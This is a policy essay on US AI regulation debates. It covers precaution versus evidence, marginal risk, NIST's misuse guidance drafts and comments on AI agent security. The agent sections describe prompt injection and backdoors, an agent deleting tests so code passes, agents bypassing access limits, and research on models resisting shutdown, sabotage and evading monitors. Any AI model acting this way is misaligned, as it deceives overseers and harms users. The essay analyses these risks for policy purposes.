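The word "fear" suggests a motive and doesn't answer these reasons. The phrase in the filing is too vague to caricature any particular claim, but it doesn't rebut one either. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire*, a post not submitted to any docket, is blunter. It accuses advocacy groups of using "doomsday scenarios" to shape legislation, with fear as their primary tool.

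### False alarms and the cost to small firms

The best evidence for waiting is the record of past warnings. *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024), an essay by a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, cited two. Many people had called OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". Others had warned that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but Casado had not seen one meaningful example. The essay concluded that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond existing tools.

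These cases are evidence against the forecasters' reliability. OpenAI itself withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, so even a developer's warning may be inaccurate. But the GPT-2 warnings were mostly about machine-written disinformation and spam, and a wrong forecast about a weak model is limited evidence about a much stronger one.

The argument from cost concerns both startups that must comply with a rule and startups that build on regulated models. Ramaswamy and colleagues pointed out that some startups have no lawyer on staff, so a reporting duty that a large company can absorb is a competitive threat to them. Rules limited to the largest models, like those the Center for AI Policy proposed, would spare most startups that cost. Startups that build on those models are harder to protect. If a rule led Meta to stop publishing its weights, a five-person company that relied on them would lose its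 product even though the rule exempted it. Stout added that developers facing reporting duties might keep their projects secret until late in development, so a rule meant to increase transparency could reduce it.

Stout also argued that the market already punishes failure. When Gemini produced historically inaccurate images in early 2024, Google switched off the feature to fix it. Companies have strong reasons to fix faults that embarrass them in front of customers, but weaker reasons to prevent harm to strangers, especially harm so large that no company could pay for it.

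The case for relying on existing law has the same limit. Ramaswamy and colleagues noted that no law specifies how to build a computer, but the law forbids using one to hurt people. Punishment after the fact works when the authorities can catch offenders and victims can recover. It does much less against someone willing to die in an attack, or against a pandemic.

Some trade groups had doubts about measurement but did not oppose NIST's draft. SIIA, which represents software and information companies, asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance yet existed. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the draft and asked for incident reporting.

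### When the first event is very large

Waiting for harm works well when harms start small and happen often, because officials can learn from the early ones. It works badly when the first event is the catastrophe. ICLE's own comment contains a standard that shows why. Stout faulted the EU AI Act for presuming that large models are risky without asking how likely harm is, and contrasted it with the Hand formula in American negligence law. Under that formula, skipping a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

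*B* < *P* × *L*

The formula also applies to harms that have never happened. Suppose a set of safety tests costs $10 million and has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a pandemic that would cost $1 trillion. The expected benefit is $100 million, so the tests are worth doing. If the chance is one in a million, the expected benefit falls to $1 million and the tests aren't worth doing. People who call the risk speculative are right that nobody knows *P* with any precision, but not knowing *P* is different from knowing that it is close to zero. A demand for "observed impacts", which Stout also made, treats the two alike.

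Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the fullest reply to the argument for waiting in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. That record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. They also argue that the available evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise lists proprietary information among the obstacles to judging risk. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may be ineffective or harmful and late action may leave society exposed.

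Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on releasing a certain model is a substantive rule, while requirements to register large models, document tests or report incidents are process rules. They concede that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is not a reason to postpone process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. By their count, in February 2025 the United States had fully put in place one of 15 process measures, its AI Safety Institute, and the EU had nine.

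This distinction weakens all three comments. NIST's draft mostly advised developers to assess, test and document, and the executive order's requirements for developers were mainly about reporting. Saying that we do not know enough yet is a poor objection to either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that carefully designed policy can speed up the science that later decisions depend on.

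Opponents can answer that process rules also cost money and tend to grow into substantive rules, which is close to NetChoice's worry about voluntary standards. Casper and colleagues reply that major developers have already committed to the most burdensome steps, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded officials. The first reply does little for small firms, and the second assumes that officials would read the information without bias, which companies have some reason to doubt.

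Their comparison with tobacco is less convincing. They print three quotations asking for more evidence before action, with the subjects removed, and invite readers to guess the sources. One is from a doctor testifying on smoking in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues opposing California's SB 1047. The three sound alike, but by 1965 researchers had already tied smoking to large numbers of deaths, and the industry was denying evidence that existed. Someone who truthfully says evidence does not yet exist will use much the same words. The quotations show that companies can abuse the argument, but they don't prove that Lofgren or NetChoice did.

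### How much evidence commenters supply

Companies that ask regulators to follow the evidence could supply some of it in their comments. In November 2026, Tran and colleagues published a study of how often they do, using a language model to extract citations from 2,664 comments. In comments labelled by hand, the model found between 81 and 90 percent of the citations. The researchers then compared commenters, adjusting for comment length and for differences between organizations and dockets.

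| Type of commenter | Sources cited, relative to a company's comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 |
| Companies | 1.00 |
| Trade associations | 1.67 |
| Governments | 2.15 |
| Civil society | 2.32 |
| Universities | 2.40 |

A company comment of typical length cited about four sources, so a university comment of the same length would cite nearly ten. The differences among the bottom four rows are too small to be statistically reliable.

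Companies cited mostly websites, and cited 83 percent fewer research articles and 94 percent fewer legal sources than websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the companies' rate but were no more likely to cite research, which suggests that companies leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. Universities cited research about eight times as often as companies.

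Companies were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work, and 38 organizations of several kinds accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. About 42 percent of the research articles cited were preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between groups.

Tran and colleagues conclude that companies' thin sourcing conflicts with their calls for evidence-based policy. The study's numbers show only that companies as a group cite sources less than other organizations do. The researchers did not examine what each citation was for or whether citations changed any official's mind. The dockets they studied cover AI policy in general, so the ratios do not show how well companies support the claim that catastrophic risk is speculative. Commenters who say evidence is missing also have less to cite than those who say it exists. And a company can offer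 its own test results, as Anthropic did in its Action Plan filing, without citing anyone.

NetChoice's comment has a single footnote, to the executive order, and ICLE's has dozens, but neither cites a test of whether a model helps anyone build a weapon or break into a network. In the section of ICLE's comment where Stout calls the risks hypothetical, the outside sources are press coverage of Gemini's images and two economics articles on how firms raise their rivals' costs.

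### What tests of cyber capability found in 2026

In December 2024, Casado wrote that discussion of AI's marginal risks was "still very much based on research questions and hypotheticals". Tests have since provided much of the missing evidence about cyberattack risks.

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had declined to release generally. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier ones at a time when cyber performance was already improving rapidly. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack to steal data from a fictional company's network, which the institute estimated would take human experts about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22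 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and was still improving when it reached the testers' computing limit.

UC Today noted that the model finished The Last Ones in only a minority of attempts and still struggled with a harder simulation called Cooling Tower. About a month later, in May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of progress, because no model had finished that simulation before. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* says Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, so the result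 bears on attacks against infrastructure.

These results weaken the claim that nobody can measure the risk, at least for cyberattacks. They also change the lesson of GPT-2, because in 2019 no government institute existed to check OpenAI's warning about its own model, whereas in 2026 one tested Anthropic's model and found large gains. The tests were simulations, so they do not show actual damage, and a company with alert defenders may be harder to attack. AI agents have caused incidents outside tests, which a later section covers, but none has been a catastrophe. A commenter who insists on an observed catastrophe could therefore still call the risk speculative.

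AI models are changing quickly, which is a problem for anyone who wants regulators to wait. NIST took about six months to go from its first misuse draft to its second. After about one month, Mythos Preview's successor completed a simulation that every earlier model had failed. An agency that waited for firm evidence before drafting would be describing models that developers had already replaced.

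Cyberattack is also the easiest of the four concerns to test, because researchers can build a fake network and let a model attack it. They can't safely let a model help a novice make a nerve agent, a problem NIST listed among its seven difficulties, noting that realistically imitating an attacker may be too dangerous or unethical. The measurement objection therefore remains much stronger for chemical and biological weapons, where testers have to rely on partial substitutes such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks.

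## Marginal risk and the two drafts of NIST's misuse guidance

Many commenters who doubted that anyone could measure AI's dangers did not ask officials to drop the subject. They asked them to count only the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, which is its marginal risk. The idea is a subtraction:

*marginal risk* = *expected harm with the model* − *expected harm with existing tools*

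Expected harm means the probability of harm multiplied by its size, as in the Hand formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to make a poison gas and that each success kills ten people on average. With search engines and textbooks alone, 1 percent succeed, so 100 people die. A company then releases a model that raises the success rate to 2 percent, and 200 people die. The model's marginal risk is the difference, 100 deaths a year.

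Suppose anyone can already download an older model, and 1.8 percent succeed with it. The toll without the new model is then 180, so the new model adds only 20.

| What attackers would otherwise use | Deaths without the new model | Deaths with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Older models that anyone can download | 180 | 200 | 20 |

The new model is equally dangerous in both rows, and only the baseline differs. The estimate of 20 is better for a company deciding on a single release, because nobody can withdraw the older models, but it can mislead a government writing rules for all developers. Five releases in a row could each add 20 deaths and stay under a limit of 25, yet add 100 deaths in total.

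The number of people who try can also change. If the new model makes the attempt look easy enough that 1,500 people try, 300 die, and the marginal risk over search engines doubles to 200 deaths. A test that measures only how often a given person succeeds would miss this.

### The Commerce Department's report on open weights

Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments in February 2024 and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, that July.

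Another baseline for an open-weight model is the same model offered as an online service with its weights kept private. SIIA (2024) said it had urged NTIA to assess risk at each level of access, from fully closed models to fully open ones, and had told NTIA that staged release and licence terms could reduce some risks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said it had argued in its comment to NTIA that access to weights lets people find and patch flaws quickly.

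NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to collect evidence and be ready to act on it. It also recommended judging open models by marginal risk, so that officials would not hold them to stricter rules than alternative systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. The advice favored developers of open models.

### Marginal risk in NIST's two drafts

NIST, which like NTIA is part of the Commerce Department, published the first draft of its misuse guidance in the same month. The Chamber complained that NIST had not harmonized the draft with NTIA's marginal risk standard. The AI Alliance wanted the two explicitly aligned, and wrote that one of NIST's practices "mandates" safeguards without adequately weighing benefits or considering marginal risk.

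The Alliance's description was unfair. The guidance was voluntary, and the practice in question called for safeguards "proportionate to the model's misuse risk". Elsewhere, NIST told developers to weigh benefits when setting their limits. It had already advised them to estimate how much a model would help an attacker compared with alternatives such as other models and digital tools.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2024) acknowledged that NIST already offered some guidance on comparing models but asked for a fuller approach. Its two baselines were existing technology, such as search engines and Wikipedia, and models that developers have already released. Sayash Kapoor, who signed the comment, had co-written a paper that NIST cited in the July draft beside its advice on comparing a model with alternatives, so NIST had the idea from academic work before any of these comments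 arrived.

In the January 2025 draft, NIST limited the whole document to the "additional or novel misuse risk" that a model introduces, which it called "marginal risk." It told developers to measure each threat against the tools attackers already have. The Chamber, SIIA, the Alliance and the Princeton researchers had all favored this approach, so the change can't be credited to any one of them. The idea was already in the earlier draft, and the revision mainly made it more prominent.

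NIST did not say which baseline to use. Its examples, "existing models or other digital tools", cover both rows of the table above, so a developer who wants a low estimate can compare a new model with the most dangerous one already available. The Princeton researchers wanted developers to update their estimates regularly as others openly release more capable models. Updating keeps each estimate accurate but raises the baseline with every release. Publishing a second estimate against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022, would show the accumulated change.

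### Seven objectives, reworded

Both drafts have seven objectives in the same order, each with suggested practices under it.

| | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anticipate potential misuse risk | Identify potential misuse risk |
| 2 | Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Plan to manage misuse risk |
| 3 | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) |
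| 4 | Measure misuse risk | Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments |
| 5 | Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Mitigate misuse risk before deployments |
| 6 | Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Monitor and respond to misuse |
| 7 | Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Disclose misuse risk management practices |

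In its comment on the July draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed reordering the guidance to follow a model's life, from the assessment before training to the analysis after an incident. It also proposed splitting the sixth objective so that responding to misuse would be a separate task. The Center for AI Policy asked for a roadmap showing when to carry out each practice in its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

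NIST kept the order and the single sixth objective, but added a diagram that matches objectives to stages of development. The Center for AI Policy's comment on the January draft, *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), counts the extra detail on timing among the changes that matched the group's feedback. IAPS could equally claim that this change matched its own feedback.

Wording is a poor guide to influence, as one of SIIA's requests shows. When SIIA asked NIST to label practices without technical guidance "aspirational", it pointed out that Colorado had already built NIST guidance into its AI law, so legislators could turn advice that nobody yet knew how to follow into a duty. The July draft had defined every objective as "an aspirational outcome". In January NIST changed this to "a target outcome", but added a note saying that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current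 science, and that the practices may then serve mainly as steps towards them. SIIA got most of the substance of its request without the label, although NIST did not mark individual practices as SIIA had asked.

### Thresholds and the advice to stop

The July draft gave developers several reasons to hold a model back. NIST weakened most of them in January.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
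| Limits on risk | Define a risk threshold for each threat | Match safeguards to the model's expected capabilities, and consider the organization's risk tolerance |
| Weak protection against theft | Adjust or halt development until the risk is under control | The same advice, for when a developer learns that the risk has increased |
| A release that is too risky | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
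| No adequate safeguard exists | Change the development plan significantly, or do not develop the model at all | Change the plan significantly, and delay development if necessary |

The last row comes from the appendix table that NetChoice had quoted without its conditions. NIST's label for that row still begins "Stop developing a model", but the text beside it now mentions only a delay.

SIIA had pressed NIST hardest on releases. It called the fifth objective extremely difficult for any developer to meet, and perhaps impossible for a developer of open models. It also predicted that people would read "managing" a risk as reducing the chance of harm to zero. The Princeton researchers suggested that when a model adds little risk, developers should consider alternatives to delaying or halting its release, such as helping likely targets defend themselves. NIST moved toward both requests without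 fully meeting either.

The change in thresholds has a more mixed history. Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, thought risk estimates were too unreliable to decide whether a model should be released. They preferred capability thresholds, which are limits set in advance on what a model can do in tests. A developer whose model crossed one could release it only with adequate safeguards. NIST adopted part of this approach by telling developers to match safeguards to capabilities, but it did not tell them to decide in advance when a capability becomes unacceptable without safeguards.

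The Center for AI Policy, a group worried about catastrophe, had praised the July draft's risk thresholds. The next draft did not keep them, partly because researchers who shared that worry had criticized the same passage. In March 2025 the center asked NIST to recommend that companies decide what risk is unacceptable before they measure it. A company that measures first can set the limit just above its result.

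The two sides made similar requests about benefits. The AI Alliance wanted NIST to give AI's benefits as much attention as its risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the research institute Data & Society (2024) wanted clearer advice on how developers should balance risks, benefits and uncertainty. In its January draft, NIST told developers to consider the costs and benefits of the safeguards they plan. The Center welcomed the draft's guidance on weighing benefits against risks, but the Alliance did not get the broader account it had wanted of AI's contribution to growth and society.

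### Open models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them, monitor how people use them or stop someone from removing the safeguards. The AI Alliance argued that NIST had written much of the July draft for companies that keep control of their models. It noted that theft hardly matters for a model that anyone may download, and asked NIST not to imply that developers should keep their models closed.

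In response, NIST added "(if necessary)" to the title of the third objective and explained that some models warrant careful storage. The July draft had already limited the objective to cases where secrecy was needed to manage misuse, so the edit mostly made an existing condition more visible.

The AI Alliance also suggested that developers of open models set up ways for people to report harmful outputs. In January, NIST advised developers of models with available weights to "maintain a feedback mechanism to learn of misuse incidents", one of the closest matches between the Alliance's comment and the new text. The Alliance's suggestion of paying people to report flaws was already in the July draft.

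Others had also asked for open models to be treated separately, but not always more leniently. The Center for Data Innovation wanted guidelines suited to both open and closed models. The GovAI researchers agreed that openness has large benefits, but wanted more extensive risk assessment before anyone published the weights of a highly capable model. They also wanted developers not to publish models more capable than all existing ones. This last rule strictly applies the released-models baseline. A model no better than those already available probably adds little danger, but nobody has yet seen what attackers would do with a better one.

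NIST did not adopt that rule. It suggested that developers consider offering a model as an online service before publishing its weights, to learn about its effects while they can still withdraw it. It also kept the warning that publication is very hard to reverse. SIIA had mentioned staged release to NTIA, and the GovAI researchers had asked developers to consider alternatives to open release, so both had reason to welcome the suggestion.

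The AI Alliance's statement that NIST adopted many of its recommendations is therefore a fair description of the text. As a claim that the AI Alliance influenced NIST, it is strongest for the feedback mechanism and the heading on theft.

### Everyone else in the supply chain

The July draft mentioned other businesses but explicitly focused on the company that first builds a model. The Chamber said this put "unrealistic responsibilities" on developers. SIIA wanted guidance for the whole AI supply chain, and the AI Alliance suggested that NIST either cover everyone in the chain or ask less of developers.

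NIST responded with a new section on eight groups:

- companies that rent out computing power
- websites that host models
- businesses that adapt models or build products on them
- app stores and other distribution platforms
- outside evaluators and auditors
- academic researchers
- government agencies
- users and the public

NIST added these groups while removing little of its guidance for developers, who remain the main audience. This is closer to what the GovAI researchers had requested, which was to keep the focus on developers and add more advice for downstream businesses and computing providers. NIST advised computing providers to protect model weights, as the researchers had suggested, but did not advise them to check the identity of customers running very large training jobs, another of the researchers' examples.

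The Princeton researchers had also suggested giving defenders of what they called attack surfaces early access to new models. Attack surfaces are the places an attack would hit, such as a social media platform or the software in a power plant. The January draft adds an entry on working with others to put protections in place, including fixing vulnerable infrastructure and screening orders for synthetic DNA. It also suggests letting cybersecurity professionals use a model to fix bugs before its wider release.

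The Center for Democracy & Technology told NIST in 2025 that the draft had taken up several themes it had raised, including the role of other actors. The Center for AI Policy also praised the draft's expanded coverage of other actors. Business groups, academics and nonprofits had all asked for this change, so it is impossible to tell whose comment persuaded NIST.

A much smaller edit is easier to trace. The GovAI researchers' suggested wording for NIST included advice that developers consider physical security alongside cybersecurity. In the corresponding passage, NIST changed "security practices" to "information security and physical security practices". The researchers took the point from a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in 2023, so NIST could have found it there too.

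### What developers disclose

SIIA warned that published safety information could become a "roadmap for malicious behavior" and that companies might hold back models for fear of lawsuits. The Chamber asked NIST to make clear that developers need not publish their documentation.

The July draft told developers to share information with people who were independent of the company and "empowered to provide accountability", for instance by publicly disclosing its failings. The January draft dropped this advice and told developers to share details with other businesses in the supply chain, as appropriate, to advance the science of AI safety. It added that a developer might share sensitive material only with national security authorities. It kept the advice to publish regular transparency reports.

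For people who want outsiders to check developers, this cut probably matters more than the change from stopping to delaying, because the decision to stop was always the developer's. NIST partly made up for the cut by describing how outside evaluators and auditors could help hold developers accountable, but it no longer advised developers to give anyone that power.

Requests for more disclosure had modest results. The GovAI researchers wanted the guidance to fit the safety commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and NIST suggested aligning transparency reports with those commitments. The researchers also wanted reports of near misses and a distinction between safety and security incidents, but NIST added neither to its advice on reporting. The Center for Data Innovation had asked for a way to report incidents, which the July draft already contained.

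### The chemical, biological and cyber appendices

NIST listed the expanded guidance on chemical, biological and cyber risks among its main updates. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse is about 16 pages long, and another covers cyberattacks. A third new appendix explains how to design tests.

The chemical and biological appendix advises developers to consider who might attack and what obstacles they would face. It separates governments from other attackers and describes three kinds of non-government attacker: an organized violent group with some money, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Its sample scenarios include releasing a known pathogen that could start a pandemic, spreading a chemical in a crowded place, and designing a new or enhanced agent. It also suggests considering accidents by researchers who lack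 safety training, which goes slightly beyond deliberate misuse.

NIST wrote there that detailed profiles of attackers are mainly necessary when a model may extend what malicious people can do. For other models, it said, developers can typically rely on simpler methods, such as comparison with similar models already in use. So NIST chose no baseline in the main text, but for chemical and biological weapons it gave most weight to the models already available. This spares smaller developers much work, but a dangerous model may get little scrutiny if an equally dangerous one came out earlier.

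The appendix on testing describes uplift studies, which measure marginal risk directly. Researchers can compare novices who carry out a laboratory procedure with a model's help to novices who do it without that model. The second group's tools are the baseline. If that group has only a search engine, the study measures what the model adds to a search engine. The measured uplift will usually be smaller if the group can also use last year's model. For safety, researchers can use a harmless biological agent that resembles a dangerous one.

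Commenters had asked for this kind of help, though not necessarily for these appendices. The AI Alliance objected that NIST wanted developers to measure threats without telling them how to describe or rank those threats. SIIA wanted technical guidance for every practice, and the Chamber noted the lack of specific instructions for red-teaming (structured attempts to break a system's safeguards). The GovAI researchers recommended uplift studies, while the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society suggested consulting epidemiologists and public health experts. The Center for Data Innovation wanted NIST to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those from chatbots.

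In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum telling NIST's AI Safety Institute to issue guidance on testing and managing risks from dual-use models. NIST cited the memorandum at the start of the January draft. The appendices might well have appeared even if no company had commented.

### What stayed outside the guidance

NIST excluded accidental harm from both drafts, which rules out failures of critical systems and most cases of loss of control. MIRI and the Center for AI Policy accepted this limit in 2024 and asked for separate guidance on misalignment. The Center for AI Policy repeated the request in 2025, this time naming loss of control.

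The introduction to NIST's July draft listed "aid deception and obfuscation" among the ways people could misuse models, but the January draft dropped the phrase. The executive order's definition, which includes models that evade human control through deception, stayed in a note and in the glossary. Loss of control therefore rates as "mention only" on the survival scale, while chemical, biological and cyber misuse remain recommended practices, with far more detail than before. NIST gave no reason for dropping the phrase. Stout had criticized the part of the definition about evading human control in a comment for ICLE, but that comment was in the NTIA docket.

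Groups concerned with present harms also failed to persuade NIST. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society wanted the guidance to cover discrimination and bias, since people can misuse models to cause both, but NIST did not change the scope. In 2025 the Center for Democracy & Technology accepted that no single document could cover every risk, and asked that developers keep working on the risks this one left out.

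### The document since March 2025

*Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, responds to the January draft and draws on the institute's research into malicious use and model openness. It is dated March 14, the day before the deadline.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to serve as industry's main contact in government for testing AI models. The January draft's two appendices on particular threats cover the same risks, so the renaming did not remove the reason for the guidance. But the word "demonstrable" favors commenters who want evidence of danger before officials act.

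NIST's announcement of the January draft, last updated in February 2025, mentions no final version. A March 2026 note added to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), on the website of the auditing company BABL AI, describes the guidance as an active initiative as of August 2025. This is weak evidence and does not show that anyone was still revising the text. Neither page describes a version later than the January draft, so the gains and losses discussed here are provisional. If CAISI finishes the document, it could restore what NIST removed or cut further.

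## How comments on AI agents turn loss of control into a security question

NIST left unintended harm out of its misuse guidance, but in January 2026 it asked about such harm directly in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, with enough freedom to choose and carry out actions. The public had until March 9 to reply, and more than 930 organizations and individuals did, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

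### What NIST asked about

NIST set ordinary software bugs aside and described three risks that come from the model inside an agent:

- Outside attack: someone feeds the model hostile data. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and the agent obeys them while working for its user.
- Backdoor: someone deliberately builds hidden behavior into the model.
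- Uncompromised model: nobody has tampered with the model, but it does harm anyway. NIST gave two examples. In specification gaming, a system meets the literal terms of a task and defeats its purpose, as when an agent told to make a program pass its tests deletes the tests. A model with misaligned objectives pursues aims its makers did not intend.

Loss of control comes into the docket through the question of AI models that misbehave even though no attacker has compromised them, but NIST had framed this as a security concern before anyone commented. It asked about such models only where they threaten "confidentiality, availability, or integrity", the three properties that security staff protect in computer systems. It mentioned catastrophic harm, including from chemical and nuclear weapons, as a possible future result of security vulnerabilities.

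NIST's numbered questions were narrower still. They included resistance to prompt injection as an example of a useful control but didn't mention specification gaming or misaligned objectives, so a company could answer every question without discussing either.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), published by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reviews more than 80 substantive filings. Wallsten and Lam found a consensus that indirect prompt injection was the top threat. Only one of their ten main findings involves harm by an uncompromised agent. In that finding, they report that Anthropic and Microsoft thought federal definitions of a security incident did not fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm.

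### Harm without an attacker

Anthropic (2026) gave the uncompromised agent the most prominent place. It divided the new problems into two categories, and put first an agent that nobody has hijacked or misused, and that stays within its permissions, but still does harm. It gave three examples:

- A user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and emails from a certain person. The agent deletes everything in either group, when the user meant only the emails in both.
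- An agent with no access to email sends a message anyway, by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent barred from the personnel system works out people's salaries from budget documents and offer letters that it may read.

Anthropic argued that NIST's publications had no category for these cases. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident depends on someone acting "without lawful authority", but the users had authorized these agents' access. NIST's guide to incident response lists seven sample incidents, and each begins with "an attacker". NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems excludes design flaws, and its misuse guidance excludes accidents.

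In the April 2024 draft of its generative AI profile, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST named misaligned goals and deceptive behavior by AI systems as a risk. Anthropic pointed out that NIST dropped this language from the final version that July.

Anthropic wanted NIST to develop shared terms and did not ask for a rule. It conceded that no definition could settle every case, because whether an action counts as a failure often depends on what the user wanted.

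Anthropic's three examples are mild. None of these agents hides what it is doing or resists correction, and a careless human assistant could make the mistake with the emails. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic cited its tests of whether models can carry out sabotage and whether monitors catch them, and said these tests gave "meaningful but incomplete coverage". Anthropic took the concern more seriously than any other company, but its main examples narrowed it, leaving out the systems that conceal malign goals, which METR had warned the White House about a year earlier.

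### Rogue action, identity and permissions

Comments from four other industry groups show how they treated the concern: the Frontier Model Forum (2026), the developers' nonprofit; TechNet (2026), a network of technology executives; the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2026); and the Business Software Alliance, or BSA (2026).

| Filer | Harm by uncompromised agents | Security measures it stressed | Existing frameworks |
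|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First of its two categories | Isolated environments, limits on tools, defenses against prompt injection | Add the missing definitions |
| Frontier Model Forum | Possible under "rogue action", which it links mainly to prompt injection | Resistance to prompt injection, control of privileges, testing | Add guidance where older controls fall short |
| TechNet | Named, as a reason for agent identity | Layered controls, agent identity | Update NIST's existing documents |
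| CCIA | Little beyond agents misreading one another | Minimum permissions, human approval of consequential actions | Follow voluntary, risk-based frameworks |
| BSA | Autonomous actions that need oversight | Tracking agents and their permissions, checking the supply chain | Modernize traditional defenses without replacing them |

The Frontier Model Forum put "rogue action", which sounds like loss of control, at the top of its list. It defined the term as "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating behaviors", which is broad enough to include misaligned behavior. But the only cause it then discussed was prompt injection, in which an outsider misleads the agent. The three-page filing mentions prompt injection seven times and never mentions misalignment.

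TechNet came closer to Anthropic's point. It described "well-functioning but misaligned" agents, which stay within their permissions and still produce harmful outcomes. It mentioned them while arguing for agent identity, meaning a reliable way to tell which agent acted, who deployed it and for whom. TechNet is right that investigators need the same records to trace a misaligned agent as to trace a malicious one, but those records mostly help after the harm. TechNet also recommended kill switches and human oversight, which could stop an agent before it causes harm.

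CCIA came closest to discussing loss of control when it complained about news headlines on whether agents might become conscious. It replied that these systems lack "independent agency" and match patterns from their training data. That may be a fair answer to the headlines, but it has no bearing on the models NIST asked about, because an agent can find a shortcut nobody wanted without being conscious. CCIA did not attribute the idea of conscious machines to NIST, so it was not misrepresenting the request.

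The largest developers also asked for practical tools. Wallsten and Lam report that Google wanted benchmarks made for agents, and that Amazon described security limits as infrastructure that makes agents usable. They say OpenAI answered all nine of NIST's priority questions and three others, but they don't describe its answers.

Some smaller filers and nonprofits objected to framing the risks of AI agents as a security question. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026), from a little-known group, calls this framing "dangerously incomplete" because a technically secure agent can still cause catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, cited research on models that resist being shut down. It argued that people and businesses would adopt agents more readily once developers had dealt with deeper problems like this.

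### Extending frameworks built around attackers

According to Wallsten and Lam, the most common request in the docket was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and the Information Technology Industry Council were among those that asked for agent-specific "overlays", which adapt an existing catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. The banking associations and TechNet made similar requests.

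There is good reason to extend these documents, since companies already run their security programs on them and a second framework would mean checking the same agent twice. The difficulty, which Anthropic identified, is that if the old documents are based on the assumption that harm comes from an attacker or a malicious user, extending them keeps that assumption unless NIST also changes the definitions. Microsoft asked for both the extension and the changed definitions, so the two requests are compatible.

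Trade associations also wanted the guidance to stay voluntary. Wallsten and Lam doubt it would stay voluntary, for much the same reason NetChoice gave in 2024, and they add insurers to the list of those who may adopt NIST standards.

They also worry that whichever design NIST picks for agent identity could become a barrier to entry. They credit only ACT, an association of app developers, with raising the effect on competition directly, but TechNet warned that "pay to play" identification schemes could shut out startups, and Anthropic objected to intermediaries that charge agents for access to websites. Several filers were promoting their own identity systems, which may help explain why identity got so much more attention than misaligned objectives.

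### Is the translation practical or incomplete?

One argument for treating loss of control as a security question is that many controls work whatever the cause of the failure. An agent that cannot reach the payroll database can't leak it, whether a criminal has hijacked the agent or the agent is pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic made a version of this argument, writing that the software and environment around a model determine how much damage a failure does, and that a design relying on perfect model behavior will eventually fail. Companies have security staff, budgets and test methods for this work, and they can do it without agreeing on whether a model really has aims.

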